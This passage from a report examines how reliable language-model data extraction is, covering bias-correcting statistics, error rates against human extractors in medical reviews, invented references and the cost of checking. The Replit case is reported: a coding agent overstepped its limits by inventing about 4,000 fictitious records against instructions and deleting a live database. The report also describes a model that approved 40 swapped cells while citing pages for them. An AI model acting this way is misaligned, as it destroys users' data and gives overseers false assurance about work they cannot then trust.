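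Estimating a regression takes more expert labels than estimating a simple share. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues compared the two methods on regressions with four explanatory variables, using four datasets and labels from four models. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

### Objections to the corrections

Critics accept that these methods remove bias but question how much precision they add. Ordinary PPI can be much less precise than using the hand-checked reports alone. Suppose only 1% of reports mention a lawsuit, and the model again has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It labels 95% of the reports correctly, but most of the reports it flags don't mention a lawsuit, and the PPI interval is 2.2 times as wide as the one from hand-checking alone.

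PPI++ should avoid this by giving the model little weight, and Angelopoulos and colleagues describe it as "essentially never worse" than either alternative. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this holds only for large samples. PPI++ estimates the model's quality from the checked rows, and that estimate is unreliable when there are few of them. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between the model's values and the correct ones exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checked rows. That minimum is 0.24 for 20 rows and 0.10 for 100. A useful model should easily exceed it, so the objection matters mainly for very small samples or poor labels. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same rows to set the weight and calculate the estimate tends to make the intervals too narrow. Splitting the sample avoids this but slightly raises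 the minimum correlation.

More model labels don't always help either. According to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), they can make an estimate less precise if their quality varies between parts of the data. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues found that DSL was usually more accurate than PPI, but on one dataset about misinformation it did worse than expert labels alone, and they could not explain why.

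The most practical objection to corrections such as DSL is that they can miss real differences. Baumann and colleagues found that these corrections made false differences much rarer, but raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and model labels. The increase is partly due to intervals that reflect the true uncertainty, since 100 hand labels contain little information and the uncorrected analysis only appeared to have more. More surprisingly, 1,000 human labels without any model gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

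This seems to conflict with the gains that Egami and colleagues report, but table size may explain the difference. The datasets that Baumann and colleagues used had at most 10,000 texts each, and 1,000 labels could cover as much as 70% of one, leaving little for the model's labels to add. In the tests by Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues, DSL also lost its advantage once experts had labelled nearly every row. A correction is therefore most useful when a table has far more rows than anyone could check.

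Researchers can also get more precision from the same hand labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports gains from keeping the model's probability for each category instead of only the most likely one. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) combines several models and obtains narrower intervals that remain valid. Both methods still need the random hand-checked sample.

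## Recorded cases and the cost of checking

Most methods for correcting an estimate rely on labels from people, and medicine has the best evidence on how people's errors compare with a model's. In a systematic review, researchers gather the studies on a question, such as whether a treatment works, and copy patient numbers, doses and results from each into a table. A meta-analysis then combines the results into one estimate. Reviewers often do the copying twice, because a wrong number can influence treatment guidelines.

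### Model and human errors in medical reviews

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of extracting data in six ongoing reviews. In one, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. In the other, people did everything. Both methods covered the same 9,341 data elements from 63 studies.

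| | AI-assisted | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Elements wrong or missing | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Elements with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Available values found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Supplied values that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |

A study had 148 elements on average, so the assisted method left about 13 errors per study and the human method about 16. About four of these were major with either method, and missed values were the most common error in both. The models used (Claude 2.1 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, and a current one would probably make fewer errors before a person checks its work.

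Estimates of how accurately people extract data vary widely. Bobrovitz (2025), in *Automation of systematic reviews with large language models*, reported 79.7% accuracy for people and 93.1% for a system called otto-SR. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a review of methods that found error rates of 15% to over 40% for people working alone.

Many apparent errors in extracted data come from estimates or unstated choices rather than misreading. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* re-extracted results from studies in published reviews. Of 46 effect estimates, 19 (41%) differed from the original reviewers' for reasons other than software. Most differed because values had to be read off a graph or because the review did not state which of several results to use. Reviewer mistakes, such as counting participants twice, explained only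 three of the differences.

A planned comparison, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), will test Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials. Its adjudicator will check only the values on which the two teams disagree, so the comparison will not count an error if both teams make the same one.

### Missed values and invented ones

Models working without human verification also missed values far more often than they invented them. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, had three models from 2024 extract data from 36 studies behind a Japanese guideline on sepsis. These are the errors in the first run, out of 208 outcome values (such as deaths in each group) per model:

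| Model | Missing | Incorrect | Fabricated | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 62 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Only five of about 250 errors were fabrications. The models could have extracted many of the missing values. When Oami and colleagues told Gemini to look for problems in its answer and improve it, its share of correct outcome values rose from 27.8% to 63.0%, averaged over three runs. The people working on the guideline had extracted the data themselves, so no treatment advice depended on the models.

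All three models did better on background information, such as study design and patient characteristics, with 82% to 92% correct. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted a background entry as correct if it contained about 80% of the information but treated a single wrong patient count as a major error.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopaedic studies and found mostly partial answers, such as an average without its range. The models sometimes attributed a surgical technique to the first operation instead of the later revision. A grounding check would miss that error because the technique does appear in the paper.

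In the health-economics review *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, incorrect values were more common than missing ones, with averages of 13.4% and 7.9%. A quarter of the cost figures were wrong, and every study had at least one error.

Fields that require judgement remain the hardest. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* compared four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 91 articles. The models matched the experts' answers in 89% to 93% of simple categories but only 3% to 16% of the most complex fields. The second range understates their accuracy because the scoring required exact matches. For one field, all four models scored zero because the answer key recorded the information in a different form.

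People and models also tend to make different kinds of errors. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of ultrasound reports, the model gpt-oss-20b got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right but had trouble with free text and categories. The human extractor rarely misunderstood a report but often failed to split a three-dimensional measurement across the three fields the database required. A fixed rule in ordinary software would prevent that mistake.

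### Whether the pooled results changed

The most detailed test of this comes from farming research. A 2015 meta-analysis of 100 papers found that two crops grown in the same field use land more efficiently when their growing seasons overlap less. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used six open-weight models to re-extract the data from 90 of those papers, then fitted the same regression.

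The human data for those 90 papers gave a slope of 0.290. With a single direct prompt, all six models' data gave a positive slope, and five were significantly above zero. But the slopes were generally steeper than the human one. The closest estimate, 0.295, had a confidence interval that included zero, probably because that model returned records for only 48 papers.

Dropped papers may explain as much of the discrepancy as wrong values do. The published slope for all 100 papers is about 0.211, so dropping ten seems to have raised it by more than a third even in the human-extracted data. The comparison also somewhat favours the models, because Lu and colleagues matched each extracted record to a human one before fitting the regression, which should have removed surplus records.

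An error in the direction of an effect is more dangerous than an error in its size. In *LUMEN*, Huang and Lin (2026) automated five medical reviews and compared 13 outcomes with published meta-analyses. Their system, which extracts data from each study three times and has a second model settle disagreements, got the direction right for all 13. When Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted each study only once, the pooled odds ratio for a biliary outcome of gallbladder surgery was 0.88 instead of 2.15, which made a more than twofold increase in the odds look like a 12% reduction.

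Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a different problem when run in a single pass. It copied each paper's own name for an outcome, so the software could not group results for the same outcome. Its data supported only six pooled analyses, compared with 34 for the full system.

Lu and colleagues' multi-stage systems mostly scored lower than a single prompt. Huang and Lin's system returns to the paper for each pass, but one of Lu and colleagues' systems built its records from tagged excerpts and sometimes lost the context. Another carried early mistakes forward and in one case produced 15 records for a paper that contained two.

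Other results are harder to interpret. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) reported a pooled effect within 0.12 standard deviations of the published one. That is close if the effect is large, but it is more than half of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call a small effect. When Bobrovitz repeated 12 reviews with otto-SR, two gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significant result. The system also found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original authors had probably missed, so the changes may have come from those studies rather than from extraction errors.

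By contrast, *Optimal Inflation Rate* (2026), a meta-analysis in economics, found no transcription errors in 31 papers that the researchers had chosen partly for their length and complexity. The task was narrower because it centred on estimates of one quantity, and the difficulties that arose concerned definitions.

### Invented references

A bibliographic reference is a record with fields for author, title, year and journal. Anyone can check whether the cited work exists, so fabricated references have been counted more thoroughly than any other kind of fabricated record in real use. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers.

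Their software searched for each title in two large databases, used a language model to remove non-academic sources and repair badly parsed titles, and looked up what remained in Google Scholar. Some genuine references always fail such a search. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before chatbots came into wide use, without labelling any single reference as invented. For August 2025 they estimated:

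| Collection | Share of references invented | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Extending the trend to December gives 146,932 invented references for 2025. The method assumes that nothing else made references harder to match. Fields with more signs of AI-written text also had more unmatched references (correlation 0.44), which supports this assumption. The estimate is probably low, because it covers only titles that do not exist and misses real papers cited for claims they do not make.

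Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references, so rejecting the worst papers would not solve the problem. About 79% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. When bioRxiv preprints with invented references were later published in journals, 85% of those references remained. References are unusually easy to check, so invented values that nobody can look up probably survive at least as often.

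Checking the references before submission would catch most fabricated ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested 69,557 citations from ten models and found that keeping only those that at least three models agreed on raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. Searching a database is still a better test, because models are less likely to agree on a genuine but obscure paper.

The study did not measure whether invented references changed any decisions, but Zhao and colleagues cite a news report about a Hong Kong professor who resigned as associate dean over AI-generated references. Other news stories they cite concern a US government report on children's health and a court filing by a leading law firm.

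### Cases from companies

In June 2026, *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026) described an investigation that found a 2025 paper by the accounting firm KPMG, also about the benefits of AI, to be full of AI hallucinations. The case is weak evidence about generated tables because the errors were in a publication, not in a working database. It suggests, however, that a firm whose business includes auditing can miss invented material in its own work.

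In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when, by his account, it filled a database with about 4,000 fictitious people despite repeated instructions not to make up data. The agent also deleted a live database of real executives and companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized for the deletion and announced a stricter separation of test and live databases. Lemkin noticed the fake people, and there is no sign that anyone based a business decision on them.

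Some software makers warn against relying on language-model features for exact figures. In August 2025 Microsoft introduced the COPILOT function, which puts a model's answer into Excel cells. On its support page, Microsoft advised users to choose ordinary formulas such as SUM for any task that requires accuracy or reproducibility, and to avoid the function for work with legal or regulatory implications. Someone who follows this advice can still use the function to sort customer comments into categories, and the number of comments counted in each category can be wrong.

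All these cases became public because someone could recognize the error. Readers can look up a reference, and Lemkin knew that the people in the database did not exist. But if a company's supplier table gives Dunmore Paper's revenue as 57 instead of 75, nobody outside the company would notice, and the company may never notice either. So the small number of public cases is poor evidence that wrong records are rare. Studies in which people extract the same data again are a much better guide to how common these errors are.

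### What extraction and annotation cost

In *ExtractBench Pro*, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 produced the largest number of perfect documents and cost 41.2 US cents a page. Zhang and colleagues report that their own company's best product came third and cost 36.6 cents a page. Codex with GPT-6 Astra came second and cost more than two and a half times as much as that product.

People are much slower. When Ferguson and colleagues built their answer key in early 2026, annotators needed 8.0 hours for each company filing. A filing averages 60 pages and about 1,300 values, which works out at 22 seconds per value. A credit agreement averages 137 pages but only 27 values, and took about 17 minutes. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, the costs compare as follows:

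| Document | Model at 41.2 cents a page | Person at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Company filing | $25 | $320 |
| Credit agreement | $56 | $12 |

The person appears cheaper for credit agreements because the agent's price here rises with the number of pages, while the person's time depends more on the number of values. But the 41.2 cents is for documents made to be hard, so ordinary ones should cost less. In Huang and Lin's five reviews, three-pass extraction cost 21 to 37 cents for a whole study.

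These prices leave out checking, which can take most of the time. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model needed 26.6 seconds per study, but the whole process, including human review, took nearly 14 minutes. That was still 22 minutes faster than extraction by hand. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports a far larger saving, $4.50 instead of about $520, but it compares unchecked model output, which was 92% accurate, with two people each extracting everything.

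### How many errors reviewers catch

The time spent on review is worthwhile only if reviewers notice the errors. *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* gives separate results for people, an AI tool and people using the tool to extract data from eye patients' records:

| Task | People alone | Tool alone | People with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, such as dates of surgery | 88.7% | 96.5% | 98.9% |
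| Advanced, such as complications after surgery | 78.9% | 92.6% | 95.6% |

If the three sets of results cover the same charts, reviewers reduced the tool's error rate by about 69% on basic tasks and 40% on advanced ones, so they did more than accept every suggestion. But people working alone got 78.9% of the advanced items right. If the reviewers' errors had been unrelated to the tool's, they should have been able to correct about 79% of its mistakes on those items, nearly twice as many as they did.

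The suggestions may have made reviewers less careful, or the same charts may have been difficult for both people and the tool. Averages cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a trial could. It would show some reviewers a wrong value and others an empty field for the same item, then compare how many in each group enter the correct value.

People can rely too much on a model even when its help raises their average accuracy. In a pilot for *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers' accuracy rose from 80% to 85% when they could see a model's suggestions, and their time per task fell from 114 to 83 seconds. They may have corrected many of their own omissions but also accepted some wrong suggestions, making errors they would have avoided alone.

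A table filled in by a model should help reviewers most with values that are easy to overlook. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* suggests that a person searching many notes under time pressure may stop at the first plausible value or miss a mention. A value suggested by the model shortens that search. An empty cell gives the reviewer no starting point, which may be why missed values were still the most common error after verification in Gartlehner and colleagues' study. Reviewers should therefore have separate instructions to search for values the model left blank.

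Page references can also create false confidence. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* swapped two columns and two rows of a table and asked a model to check it against the sources. The model approved all 40 wrong cells and cited page numbers for them. A reviewer who took the page numbers as proof would have missed errors they could have found by opening those pages.

### Full review, flagged fields and random samples

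Suppose 3% of the 100,000 values in a table are wrong. Checking a value takes nine seconds and costs $0.10, reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see, and each remaining error costs $5 on average. A scoring method flags 20% of the values, and these include 70% of the errors.

| What people check | Cost of checking | Errors left | Cost of those errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 3,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
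| A random 1,000 values | $100 | 2,976 | $14,880 | $14,980 |
| Flagged values | $2,000 | 1,320 | $6,600 | $8,600 |
| Everything | $10,000 | 600 | $3,000 | $13,000 |

Checking the flagged values is cheapest here. The earlier break-even rule assumed that reviewers correct every error they see. If they miss some, checking a group of values pays for itself when

cost of an error > cost of a check / (share of values wrong × share of errors caught)

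For the flagged values, this threshold is $0.10 / (0.105 × 0.8), or about $1.20. It is about $11 for the rest, because only 1.1% of them are wrong. Full review therefore makes sense for drug doses or large payments, where one error can cost far more than $11.

The result also depends on what share of the errors reviewers catch. If they caught only half of the errors they saw, full review would cost $17,500 in total, which is more than not checking at all. Checking only the flagged values would cost $11,750, which is still less than not checking.

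Checking a random sample of a table gives an estimate of its error rate but corrects only the errors in the sample. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)*, two people checked 1,075 fields from 25 of 220 reviews and found 92.8% of them correct. If the other 195 reviews had as many fields per review and the same error rate, they contained about 600 more errors, and the sample alone cannot show where they are.

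Reviewers who miss errors will also underestimate the error rate. In the example, 1,000 random values would contain about 30 errors, but reviewers would find only 24 and put the rate at 2.4% instead of 3%. Having two people check the sample independently reduces this underestimate and adds little work. A second sample, drawn only from the unflagged values, should contain about 11 errors per 1,000, so finding 30 would mean the flags were barely better than chance.

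Different fields in the same table may need different levels of checking. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* proposes three levels of automation for medical reviews, depending on how difficult and risky each type of data is. In Oami and colleagues' sepsis studies, the outcome values used in the pooled estimates made up 208 of the 712 cells. Checking all of those and a small sample of the background information would take well under half as many checks as checking every cell.
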